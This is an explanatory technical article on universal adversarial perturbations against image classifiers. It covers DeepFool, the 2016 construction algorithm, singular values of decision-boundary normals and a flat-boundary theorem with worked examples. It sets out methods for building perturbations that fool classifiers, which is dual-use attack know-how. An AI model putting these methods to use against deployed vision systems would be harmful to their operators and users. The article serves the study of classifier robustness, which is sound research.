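# Singular values of decision-boundary normals and universal adversarial perturbations

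## What are universal perturbations and boundary normals?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that, when added to photographs, changes the label an image classifier gives to most of them. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a category such as "whale" or "flagpole". Researchers already knew that tiny alterations can mislead classifiers. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) traces the first algorithm for finding such alterations to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. But a separate alteration had to be computed for each photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one alteration works on most photographs, including photographs not used to compute it.

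They also offered a partial explanation. The boundary between images that receive different labels seems to face in related directions near different photographs. To measure how related these directions are, they collected them in a matrix and looked at its singular values, a standard summary of how many independent directions a set of vectors contains.

### Images, labels and norms

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of d = 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. Adding a perturbation v to an image x means adding the two lists number by number. A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k. Its label for x, written k̂(x), is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. It divides the space into regions, and the label is constant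 within each region. If there are only two classes, one function f is enough. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

The literature measures how small a perturbation is with p-norms. The p-norm of a vector v is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of its entries, each raised to the power p. For p = 2 this is ordinary length. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more, and the limiting case, the ∞-norm, is the largest entry in absolute value. The vector (3, −4), for example, has a 2-norm of 5 and an ∞-norm of 4. An image perturbation with an ∞-norm of 10 changes no colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255, while a limit on the 2-norm caps the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot.

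With this in hand the definition is short. A vector v is a universal perturbation for a classifier if

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ  and  P( k̂(x+v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over natural images x. The number ξ caps the size of v, and δ is the share of images that may keep their label. The probability in the formula is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when someone adds v.

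Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited perturbations to ξ = 2000 in the 2-norm or ξ = 10 in the ∞-norm. The average validation image has a 2-norm of about 50,000 and an ∞-norm of about 250, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm. However, a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 10 meets the ∞-norm limit but has a 2-norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the 2-norm limit. Later work usually used the ∞-norm limit of 10 out of 255.

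The fooling rate differs from the error rate, which is the share of images with a wrong label. If v is zero, the fooling rate is zero, but the error rate is still that of the unperturbed images. An image that keeps the same wrong label counts as an error but not as fooled, and one that goes from one wrong label to another counts as both. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that pushing a misclassified image over the nearest boundary might correct its label, and such an image also counts as fooled.

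### The shortest way to the boundary

For a single image x, the minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector that moves x to the decision boundary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives its two defining properties: its length is the distance from x to the boundary, and it is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches.

The perturbation r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary because it is the shortest one that reaches it. Let z = x + r(x), and suppose r(x) met the boundary there at a slant. Then some direction u along the boundary would point partly back towards x, so r(x)·u would be negative. Moving a small distance t along the boundary from z in the direction u gives a point whose squared distance from x is ‖r(x)‖² + 2t r(x)·u, plus terms of order t². For small enough t, the negative middle term outweighs the t² terms, so the new point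 is closer to x than z is. This contradicts z being the closest boundary point. The argument needs a smooth boundary at z, because at a corner, such as where three classes tie, there is no single perpendicular direction.

The boundary normal is r(x) divided by its length. This unit vector gives the direction the boundary faces near x, but not the boundary's distance from x.

A linear classifier with two classes shows all this in numbers. Let f(x) = w·x + b, and let the label be the sign of f(x). The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions (a hyperplane in more), w is perpendicular to it, and the minimal perturbation has a closed form:

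r(x) = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (3, 4), f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² = 25, so r(x) = −0.8 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. Adding r(x) to x gives (0.6, 0.8), which is on the line because f is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0 there. The normal is (−0.6, −0.8). The point x = (−1, 1) is on the other side of the line, with f(x) = −4. Here r(x) = (0.48, 0.64), which has length 0.8, and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). The two points are at different distances from the line, but their normals are the same up to sign. For a linear classifier with two classes, the normals are the same up to sign for every pair of points.

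### DeepFool

A deep network has no fixed w, because its scores are nonlinear in x. The usual workaround is DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an algorithm that applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point, it replaces each class score with its tangent, the linear function with the same value and gradient there. For each rival class, it then estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It steps to the nearest of these approximate boundaries and repeats the process from there until the label changes.

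The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. If the current class leads class A by 2 points and the gradient difference has length 4, the boundary with A is 0.5 away. If it leads class B by 1 point and the gradient difference has length 1, the boundary with B is 1 away, so the algorithm steps toward A. At the end, it multiplies the sum of the steps by 1.02 so that the image lands just past the boundary.

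On the networks in the DeepFool paper, this took fewer than three rounds. The resulting vectors had on average 0.27% of the image's length for the ImageNet network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The universal perturbation, which has to work on most images at once, may have up to 4% of the image's length. That is roughly fifteen to twenty times the length of a vector made for a single image, if the two papers scaled their images alike.

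DeepFool is greedy, and its inventors did not claim that it finds the true minimum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it on a ResNet18 network with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). If a vector is minimal, shortening it even slightly should restore the original label, but DeepFool's vectors still fooled the network until they were shortened by about a tenth. The cosine between the vector and the true normal at the boundary should be 1, but the measured values were spread out below 1. Their improved method alternates DeepFool with a projection that keeps only the part of the vector along the gradient at the boundary point found so far. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, this cut the median length from 0.15 to 0.10 but took 32 gradient computations instead of 14. So a DeepFool vector scaled to length 1 is an approximate normal, and a matrix of such vectors contains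 the same error.

### The algorithm of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a universal perturbation by repeatedly running DeepFool on a set X of training images and accumulating the results in one vector.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x from X and compare the labels of x and x + v. If they already differ, go on to the next image.
3. If they agree, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra push that carries x + v over the boundary, and add this push to v.
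4. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, replace it with the nearest vector that respects the limit.
5. After a pass through X, compute the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ; otherwise make another pass.

The replacement in step 4 depends on the norm. Suppose v has become (6, 8). Under a 2-norm limit of 5, the whole vector shrinks to (3, 4). Under an ∞-norm limit of 7, only the entry above 7 changes, giving (6, 7).

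The procedure is not guaranteed to end. A push that moves one image over its boundary may bring another back, which is why the algorithm needs several passes. It also does not search for the smallest vector that works. Shuffling the images gives a different v each time. For GoogLeNet, five such vectors had visually similar patterns but were nearly perpendicular to one another (the cosine between any two was at most 0.1).

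These are the fooling rates on six networks with 10,000 images in X, an average of ten per class. "Unseen" refers to the 50,000 validation images, which were not used in the computation.

| Network | 2-norm ≤ 2000, images in X | 2-norm ≤ 2000, unseen | ∞-norm ≤ 10, images in X | ∞-norm ≤ 10, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
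| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

Fooling rates on images in X and on unseen images never differ by more than 2.4 points, so the vector's effect depends on something common to photographs in general, not on quirks of the 10,000 images in X. Each rate is for the network the vector was computed on, and the same vector fools other networks less often. CaffeNet is easier to fool than VGG-16 under the ∞-norm limit but harder under the 2-norm limit.

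Even a high fooling rate does not determine the error rate. The DeepFool paper reports an error rate of 42.6% for CaffeNet on clean images. If a perturbation changes 93.3% of the predicted labels, at least 50.7% of all images go from a right label to a wrong one, and the error rate after the perturbation is between 50.7% and 100%.

These results are for networks from 2015 or earlier, and later attacks on the same networks did better. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues compare the 2016 algorithm's 78.3% on VGG-16 and 84.0% on ResNet-152 with 97.4% and 90.2% for a 2021 method. They attribute the 2016 algorithm's slowness to its handling one image at a time and its reliance on DeepFool, one of the slower attacks. They prefer to treat the perturbation as if it were a set of network weights and train it on batches of images. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry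 Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies that found limits to using universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks (the type of all six networks above) against vision transformers.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the conference version of the 2016 paper, tested how many images the algorithm needs by varying the size of X from 500 to 4,000 for GoogLeNet. Even 500 images, about one for every two classes, gave a vector that fooled the network on more than 30% of unseen images. Later methods need far fewer images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, attacked VGG-16 with a perturbation trained to push images towards one chosen class. Its fooling rate was 87.1% with 10 ImageNet images, 92.3% with 100 and 93.6% with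 1,000, after which more images made no difference. When the images came from Places365, a collection of scenes, 10 images gave only 41.9%, but 1,000 gave 92.8%. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough. However, the 2016 algorithm fools GoogLeNet and VGG-16 at almost the same rate when it has 10,000 images, which suggests that it needed more images mostly because of the algorithm, not the network.

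### Singular values, with a small example

To compare the directions in which the boundary faces near different images, put the boundary normals of n images side by side as the columns of a matrix N. This is the normal matrix, with d rows and n columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built it from the ImageNet validation set. Four normals in three dimensions are enough to see how it works:

```
0.8    0.8    0.8    0.8
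0.6   −0.6    0      0
0      0      0.6   −0.6
```

Every column has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The four vectors differ, but each makes an angle of about 37 degrees with the first axis.

The singular value decomposition finds the direction that the columns share most, then the direction they share most among those perpendicular to it, and so on. The first singular vector u₁ is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of its squared inner products with the columns, and the first singular value σ₁ is the square root of that largest sum. Here u₁ is the first axis, (1, 0, 0). Its inner product with every column is 0.8, so the sum is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 and σ₁ = 1.6. The second and third axes each give 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so σ₂ and σ₃ are both about 0.85. These vectors are called left singular vectors. The full decomposition also has right singular vectors, which hold the weight of each image.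 For a real network, each left singular vector has as many entries as an image, so one can display it as a picture.

The squared singular values add up to 2.56 + 0.72 + 0.72 = 4, the number of columns. For any matrix, the squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries. Each column of length 1 contributes exactly 1 to that sum, so for n normals the total is always n. Dividing the sum of the first k squared singular values by n gives their share of the total. In the example, the first accounts for 64%, the first two for 82%, and all three for 100%. The 64% is also the average squared cosine between u₁ and the normals.

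The effective dimension serves the same purpose with a single number. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it is 4 / 2.56, or about 1.56. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) calls it the stable rank and shows that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. If all four normals were identical, σ₁² would be 4 and the effective dimension would be 1, as it is for the linear classifier. If n normals were mutually perpendicular, every singular value would be 1 and the effective dimension would be n.

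For unit normals, the effective dimension is 1 divided by σ₁²'s share of the sum of squared singular values, so it ignores how the remainder is distributed. A hundred normals with σ₁² = 10 have an effective dimension of 10 whether the other 90 units are spread over nine further directions or ninety. Unlike the ordinary rank, the effective dimension can also increase when a column is deleted, as *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) points out. Four copies of one normal plus a fifth perpendicular to them have an effective dimension of 5/4 = 1.25, and removing one of the copies raises it to 4/3, about 1.33.

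It is easiest to see why shared directions should help an attacker when the boundary near each image is flat. In the example, adding t times u₁ moves every image 0.8t closer to its own boundary, and every image that started closer than that crosses it. But the singular values do not depend on the signs of the columns. Replacing the first column with its negative, (−0.8, −0.6, 0), leaves all the squares unchanged, and therefore the singular values too, but the same push now moves one image away from its boundary and the other three towards theirs. The same was true of the two points on either side of the line in the linear example, where a push towards the boundary for one was a push away from it for the other. Theorems about N therefore often concern a universal direction, a vector v such that, for most images x, either x + v or x − v has a different label from x. This is a weaker property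 than being a universal perturbation, which has to work with one fixed sign.

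## What did the singular values of the boundary normals show?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the boundary normals to explain why a universal perturbation can change labels at a much smaller norm than a random vector. On CaffeNet, their universal perturbation with a 2-norm of 2000 changed the label of about 85% of validation images, while a random vector of the same norm changed only 10%. They estimated that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image.

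They also tried less naive alternatives. One was the attack on a single randomly chosen image, computed with either DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the network's loss. The others were the sum of the attacks on all the images in X and the mean of the ImageNet images. They scaled each vector to various lengths and plotted its fooling rate against length. At comparable lengths, all of these fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation.

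### Where the figure of 20,000 comes from

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance ‖r‖. To reach it, a perturbation in another direction must have length ‖r‖ divided by the cosine of its angle to the normal. The squared cosines between the normal and d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d. With d = 150,528, that is about 1/388, so a random perturbation must be roughly 388 times as long as the minimal one.

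This estimate implies a distance to the boundary of about 52 (20,000/388), a thousandth of the length of an average image. The universal perturbation has length 2000, which is 39 times that distance, so it crosses a flat boundary 52 away if its cosine with the normal is at least 1/39, or 0.026. That cosine is ten times what a random vector typically has, but the angle is still 88.5 degrees, so the universal perturbation can be almost perpendicular to every normal and still fool the classifier on most images.

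A random vector of length 2000 moves an image only about 5 units towards or away from a flat boundary, so the 10% fooling rate for random vectors fits this picture only if some images lie much closer to the boundary than 52 units.

The best universal perturbation is at least ten times shorter than a random one. If the boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near another, the two perturbations would have to be about the same length, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the normals are correlated.

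### The normal matrix of CaffeNet

"Universal adversarial perturbations" compares the singular values of the normal matrix N with those of a matrix whose columns are random unit vectors. A control like this is needed because even a matrix with unrelated columns has unequal singular values. For 10,000 random unit vectors in 150,528 dimensions, they range from about 1.26 down to about 0.74.

The singular values of N fell quickly, while those of the random matrix fell slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the normals lie in a subspace of dimension far below d. They hypothesized that universal perturbations exist partly because of this subspace, since a vector inside it has a good chance of pointing towards the boundary for many images.

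The fast decay shows that the normals are not independent random directions, but this can be true even when no small subspace contains most of them.

### What a fast decay proves: an illustration

In an invented example, there are 10,000 normals in 150,528 dimensions. Each normal is 0.1 times a fixed unit vector c plus a remainder of length 0.995. The remainder points in a random direction perpendicular to c and is different for every image. Every normal then has a cosine of 0.1 with c, which is an angle of about 84 degrees.

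The squared inner products of c with the columns add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the largest singular value is about 10. After the components along c are removed, the remainders of the columns are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the other singular values lie between about 0.74 and 1.25. On a plot, the spectrum drops from 10 to 1.25 between the first and second singular values and then declines gradually, which looks like strong evidence of low-dimensional structure.

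But the squared singular values add up to 10,000, and c accounts for only 100 of that, or 1%. The other 99% is spread over all the remaining directions. About 4,000 of them would be needed to account for half of the total, so no small subspace contains most of these normals.

Yet c is a very good universal perturbation. A push along c reaches each flat boundary at 10 times the minimal distance, compared with 388 times for a random push. For images that are 52 away from the boundary, a vector of length 520 would be enough, about a quarter of the 2000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed. A length of 2000 would be enough even if the cosine between c and the normals were only 0.026. In that case c would account for 0.07% of the normals' squared length, and the largest singular value would be below 3.

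So an attacker can do well with a direction that holds a negligible share of the normals, as long as it is the same direction for every image. It also has to have the same sign. Reverse half of the 10,000 normals, chosen at random, and compare:

| | All signs agree | Half the signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | about 10 | about 10 |
| Other singular values | about 0.74 to 1.25 | about 0.74 to 1.25 |
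| Share of squared length along c | 1% | 1% |
| Length of the average normal | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Images fooled by a push along c of just over 10 times the minimal distance | all | half |

The two spectra are identical because flipping the sign of a normal doesn't change the singular values. In the second case, c is still a universal direction, but no fixed vector along it fools more than half of the images. The length of the average normal differs between the two cases because normals with opposite signs cancel in an average.

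One of the 2016 baselines, the sum of the attacks over X, comes close to this check. It keeps the signs of the attacks, although it gives more weight to images that are far from the boundary. If the signs agree, as in the left column, the sum of the normals is almost exactly parallel to c (the cosine is 0.995), so it should work about as well as c. The attack on a single image would do much worse, because two of these normals have a cosine of only 0.01 with each other, and the push would have to be 100 times the minimal distance to fool another image. On CaffeNet, however, the sum also did far worse than the universal perturbation. This is evidence against a single direction that all normals share with the same sign, but it doesn't explain how one fixed vector can fool 85% of images when sign symmetry would limit it to half.

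Real boundaries are not flat, which may be part of the answer. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found directions in which moving an image either way leads to the same label. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a certain striped pattern to an image made the network label it "frog", and so did subtracting the pattern. This could not happen with a flat boundary, because a step away from a flat boundary never crosses it.

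### The test on held-out images

The better evidence in the 2016 paper comes from images that were not used in the decomposition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of norm 2000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors of N and added it to these images. It changed the network's label for nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

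The invented normals would fail this test. Only one of their first 100 singular vectors is a direction that the normals of new images share, and a random combination of the 100 typically has a tenth of its length along that direction. The cosine between the combination and a new normal would be about 0.01, so at norm 2000 it would move an image about 20 units towards or away from the boundary. If the images are 52 units away, under 1% of them would cross on average. For CaffeNet to reach 38% with flat boundaries, the first 100 singular vectors must capture much more than 1% of the normals' squared length.

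How much more depends on the share of the normals' squared length that lies in the subspace. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) identify this share as the quantity that matters and use it to prove lower bounds on the fooling rate. If the first k directions hold a share s of the squared length, a random vector in their span has a typical cosine of √(s/k) with a normal. With k = 100 and s = 1, the cosine is 0.1, so a push of length 2000 moves an image about 200 units toward or away from the boundary. If every image is 52 units from a flat boundary, about 40% of them cross it. That falls to about 36% with s = 0.5 and 21% with s = 0.1.

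The measured 38% is near the top of this range, as expected if the 100 directions held most of the squared length. But the calculation is too crude to settle this. Images very close to the boundary cross it whatever share the directions hold, and the 10% fooling rate for ordinary random vectors means there are quite a few such images. A curved boundary, or a second boundary on the far side of the image, would also raise the fooling rate without any change in the normals.

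Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to how the vectors were chosen. The 38% is for a vector picked at random from the subspace, whereas their algorithm looks for the direction that fools the most images. They also thought that the subspace explains why so few training images are enough, because choosing within a small set of directions takes less data than choosing among 150,528.

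### Measurements since 2016

The 2016 paper reports the spectrum only for CaffeNet and does not give the share of squared length in the first 100 directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues give a hint about that share in a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), where they remark that the subspace approximately containing a deep network's normals typically has more dimensions than the network has classes. For an ImageNet network this means more than 1,000 dimensions, over ten times the number they used in the test. They regarded this as a weakness of the explanation, because the bound they could prove for flat boundaries grows with the number of dimensions. They also reran the test on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Random vectors from the span of the normals did worse there than random vectors from a subspace chosen for the curvature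 of the boundary.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the whole experiment on speech recordings. Their network recognizes spoken commands such as "left" and "stop" from a recording of 16,000 numbers. A fixed procedure converts the recording, before it reaches the network's layers, into 3,960 features that describe how the sound's frequencies change over time. They computed DeepFool perturbations for the raw recordings and compared their singular values with those of random noise.

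In the raw recordings, the singular values of the DeepFool perturbations fell almost exactly as slowly as those of the noise. The singular values of the changes that the same perturbations cause in the 3,960 features did fall fast, and fewer than about 150 directions held most of what mattered. But the singular values of the feature changes caused by random noise also fell fast. The conversion from sound to features confines any input to a limited set of directions, so a fast decay there need not have anything to do with the decision boundary. The random unit vectors used in 2016 could not have revealed this problem. They would have shown a slow decay here too, because a vector drawn directly in feature space has not gone through the conversion.

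The fooling test did distinguish the DeepFool perturbations from random noise. Random vectors in the span of the first singular vectors of the DeepFool perturbations fooled about 48% of inputs, as long as the span had at most 100 dimensions. These vectors had a norm of 100 in feature space, about the length of the paper's universal perturbations. When the span was built from random noise in the same way, the rate was 17%. So the directions did contain information about the boundary, which the shape of the spectrum alone could not have established.

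Vadillo and colleagues also varied the size of the span, which the 2016 paper did not report doing. With 500 singular vectors, the fooling rate fell to 18%, about the same as for noise. The formula √(s/k) explains why the rate fell rather than rose. Once the first directions have captured what the normals share, each additional one raises k but adds little to s, so more of a random vector's length lies along directions that do nothing. The fooling rate for CaffeNet may likewise depend on the choice of 100 vectors.

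For image networks, the closest later spectra come from loss gradients and similar directions rather than boundary normals. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the spectrum of gradient directions at 1,000 inputs for small networks on simulated data and on images of handwritten digits, and found one eigenvalue far larger than the rest. (An eigenvalue here is a squared singular value divided by roughly the number of inputs.) They first subtracted the average direction, so the large eigenvalue reflects how the directions vary around their average. In the invented example, this subtraction would erase c entirely when all signs agree and leave it in place when half are reversed. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also reports that most FGSM perturbations of handwritten digits lie in a small subspace.

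Two measurements from 2024 suggest a long tail. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares the minimal perturbations of 10,000 samples with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the samples vary most. Most of the perturbations did not lie along the top components. The middle components contributed a lot, and some stood out from their neighbours. The lowest components each contributed little, but together they contributed a large share because there are so many of them. The pattern was similar for the three models tested on each task. These results don't give the spectrum of N, since a single direction shared by all normals could be a mixture of hundreds of data components. They do rule out the simplest guess, that a shared subspace lies along the directions in which natural images differ most.

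*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies principal component analysis to the perturbation as it appears in the channels of a hidden layer, and counts the components needed to keep 99% of the variance. The smallest share was 27.1% of 2,048 components (about 555), for ResNet50 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a short perturbation. The largest share was 91.5% of 512 (about 468), for ResNet18 under attacks that take repeated gradient steps. The perturbations occupied hundreds of directions in both cases, although 99% is a strict threshold and a few strong directions could still account for most of the variance.

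In the most recent study, *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer, which are much closer to current practice than CaffeNet. They attacked each network on 1,000 random images and examined how the singular values changed in each channel. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero. They then rebuilt Carlini–Wagner perturbations from the top 20% of their singular values. The median 2-norm was 2.44 for the rebuilt perturbations and 2.27 for the originals. Dropping singular values can't make a perturbation longer, so the rebuilt ones were presumably rescaled to make the attack work again. If so, the low-rank attack needs perturbations about 7% longer.

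These singular values and those of N measure different things. Liu and colleagues treat one colour channel of one image as a matrix of pixels, whereas each column of N is a whole perturbation. Low rank in their sense means that a perturbation has a simple spatial layout, such as stripes, and implies nothing about the perturbations for other images. Suppose that the perturbation for image 1 changes only the first row of pixels, the perturbation for image 2 only the second, and so on. Each has rank 1 as a picture, but they are all perpendicular to each other, so the singular values of N don't decay at all. If instead one pattern of pure noise worked for every image, it would have full rank as a picture, but N would have rank 1.

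Their theoretical argument has the same limit. To first order, the minimal perturbation of an image is a combination of the gradients of the class scores at that image. It therefore lies in a subspace with at most one dimension per class, which for ImageNet means at most 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions. But the gradients, and so the subspace, change from image to image. The derivation doesn't force the subspaces of different images to overlap, as a universal perturbation would require.

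One experiment by Liu and colleagues does bear on sharing between images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the gradients of one classifier. They then attacked a different classifier on other images, without access to its gradients, drawing the trial directions from the autoencoder's compressed space. For one standard attack of this type on ImageNet, the median length of the perturbation needed fell from 10.55 to about 4, so gradients from different images, and even different networks, must have some structure in common. It is harder to tell how much of this structure is a set of shared directions, because the decoder is nonlinear and because attacks restricted to smooth, low-frequency patterns are also efficient, even though they involve no training on gradients.

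## Do correlated normals imply that one small perturbation fools most images?

Correlated normals imply that one small perturbation fools most images if the boundary is flat near each image and the attacker may either add or subtract the perturbation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in 2017. If the normals lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions, some vector roughly √m times as long as the distance to the boundary changes the label of most images. This is a strong result when m is small. For a deep network, though, m is probably larger than the number of classes, and the theorem then guarantees only a perturbation several times longer than the ones attackers find.

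### The flat-boundary theorem

The theorem measures length in units of the distance to the boundary, which it takes to be the same for every image, so ‖r(x)‖ = 1. Let S be a subspace of m dimensions, and suppose that for almost every image x the projection of r(x) onto S has length at least 1 − ξ. (This ξ has nothing to do with the norm limit in the definition of a universal perturbation.) Then there is a vector v with

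‖v‖ ≤ √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that x + v or x − v has a different label from x for at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

The condition on the normals is looser than it looks. With ξ = 0.1, a unit normal's projection onto S has length at least 0.9, but its component orthogonal to S can be up to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 long. Even ξ = 0.5 only doubles the bound.

The condition on the boundary is stricter. Whenever v has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, x + v or x − v must get a different label from x. A two-class linear classifier satisfies this for v of any length. A network has to satisfy it for vectors whose length equals the bound, which may be many times the distance to the boundary, and its boundary may well curve away before v reaches that length.

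### The proof

The proof shows, without constructing v, that a random vector from S does well on average, so at least one vector in S must do that well.

1. Let ρ be the bound above, and draw v at random from all vectors of length ρ in S.
2. Each v changes the labels of some share of the images. The average of this share over all v equals the average, over all images, of the probability that a random v changes the image's label. Both count the same pairs of images and vectors, so it is enough to look at one image at a time.
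3. For a fixed image, v succeeds if |r(x)·v| ≥ 1. Because v lies in S, only the projection of r(x) onto S contributes to this product, and that projection has length at least 1 − ξ. So v succeeds if its cosine with the projection is at least 1/(ρ(1 − ξ)) in absolute value, which is δ/√(em).
4. In m dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√m with a fixed direction. A standard lemma on random projections shows that the cosine falls below δ/√(em) with probability at most δ.
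5. So every image changes its label with probability at least 1 − δ. By step 2, the average v changes at least a share 1 − δ of the labels, and some v must do at least as well as the average.

If the share of images that keep their label, averaged over random vectors of length ρ in S, is at most δ, then at most half of these vectors can leave a share of 2δ or more unchanged. With δ = 0.2, at least half of the vectors therefore change more than 60% of the labels, if the sign of the vector can be chosen separately for each image.

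### The bound in numbers

For m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is √271.8 / 0.2, or about 82 distances to the boundary.

In the simplest case, a linear classifier with L classes, class i has the score w_i·x, so the boundary between classes i and j is perpendicular to w_i − w_j. Every such difference is a combination of the L − 1 vectors w_2 − w_1, …, w_L − w_1, so the normals lie exactly in a subspace of L − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 classes, m = 999 and ξ = 0, and the bound is about 261.

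The table gives the bound for four values of m, with δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0. The last column converts the bound to pixel values for CaffeNet, using the distance of about 52 derived from the 2016 estimates.

| m | Case | Bound, in distances | Bound for CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear classifier, 2 classes | 8.2 | 430 |
| 100 | Size of the subspace in the 2016 test | 82 | 4,300 |
| 999 | Linear classifier, 1,000 classes | 261 | 13,500 |
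| 150,528 | No shared subspace | 3,200 | 166,000 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare √m with √d, the scale for random noise, which is 388 here. Comparing 261 with 388 would understate the subspace's benefit, because a random vector of length 388 typically moves an image by about one boundary distance along its normal and, with free choice of sign, changes only about 32% of labels. By the same formula, guaranteeing 80% takes a length of 3,200. For the same guarantee, a subspace of m dimensions shortens the perturbation by a factor of √(d/m), which is about 39 for m = 100 and 12 for m = 999.

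In the first row, a two-class linear classifier needs a vector of length 1, but the theorem's bound is 8.2. For larger m the gap is smaller, about a factor of two, and comes from the lemma in step 4. If the cosine follows a normal distribution, which is very nearly true for m = 100, a random vector reaches 80% at about 39 distances instead of 82.

### Why the theorem falls short for deep networks

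Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their theorem a partial explanation, because a deep network's normals need more dimensions than the network has classes. For an ImageNet network, this puts the bound on the perturbation's size above 261 times an image's distance to the decision boundary. In CaffeNet's pixel values that is 13,500, while the 2016 algorithm needed a perturbation of only 2000.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient length and doesn't rule out shorter vectors. But the theorem then doesn't explain the observed perturbations. Its bound falls to 2,000 for 85% of the images only if m is at most 12. Removing the slack in the lemma reduces the required length, but not enough. With m = 1,000, a random vector from the subspace would still need a length of about 6,500 to change 80% of the labels.

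An attacker can look for a better vector than a random one, but the gain depends on how the normals are spread within the subspace. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, every direction in the subspace would do equally well. A vector of length 2000 would then change about 42% of labels if its sign could be chosen for each image, and 21% if the sign were fixed. A flat model with this many dimensions therefore has to assume that the normals are concentrated in a few of them. The theorem cannot use this concentration because it depends on the subspace only through m.

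### Why a direction and not a vector

The theorem counts an image x as fooled if either x + v or x − v changes its label, because the guarantee would not hold for all flat boundaries with x + v alone. With a two-class linear classifier and half of the images on each side of the boundary, adding a fixed vector changes at most half of the labels, because it pushes the other half away from the boundary.

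The theorem still implies that at least a fraction 1 − δ of images change label under a fixed vector v or its negative −v. The two fooling rates therefore add up to at least 1 − δ, and the higher one is at least (1 − δ)/2, which is 40% when δ = 0.2.

With more than two classes, one perturbation can fool more than half of the images, even if all the boundaries are flat. Suppose that the weight vectors w_i are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Adding t·w_1 to an image raises the score of class 1 by t without changing the other scores, so a large enough t gives every image the label 1. This one signed vector fools every image that did not already have that label. It has to be longer than the distance from most images to their nearest boundary, because class 1 is usually not the nearest class. The flat-boundary theorem does not cover this case, since it considers only the nearest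 boundary of each image. The case may matter in practice, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that GoogLeNet's universal perturbation moved most images to a few dominant labels.

### The flat model against the 2016 measurements

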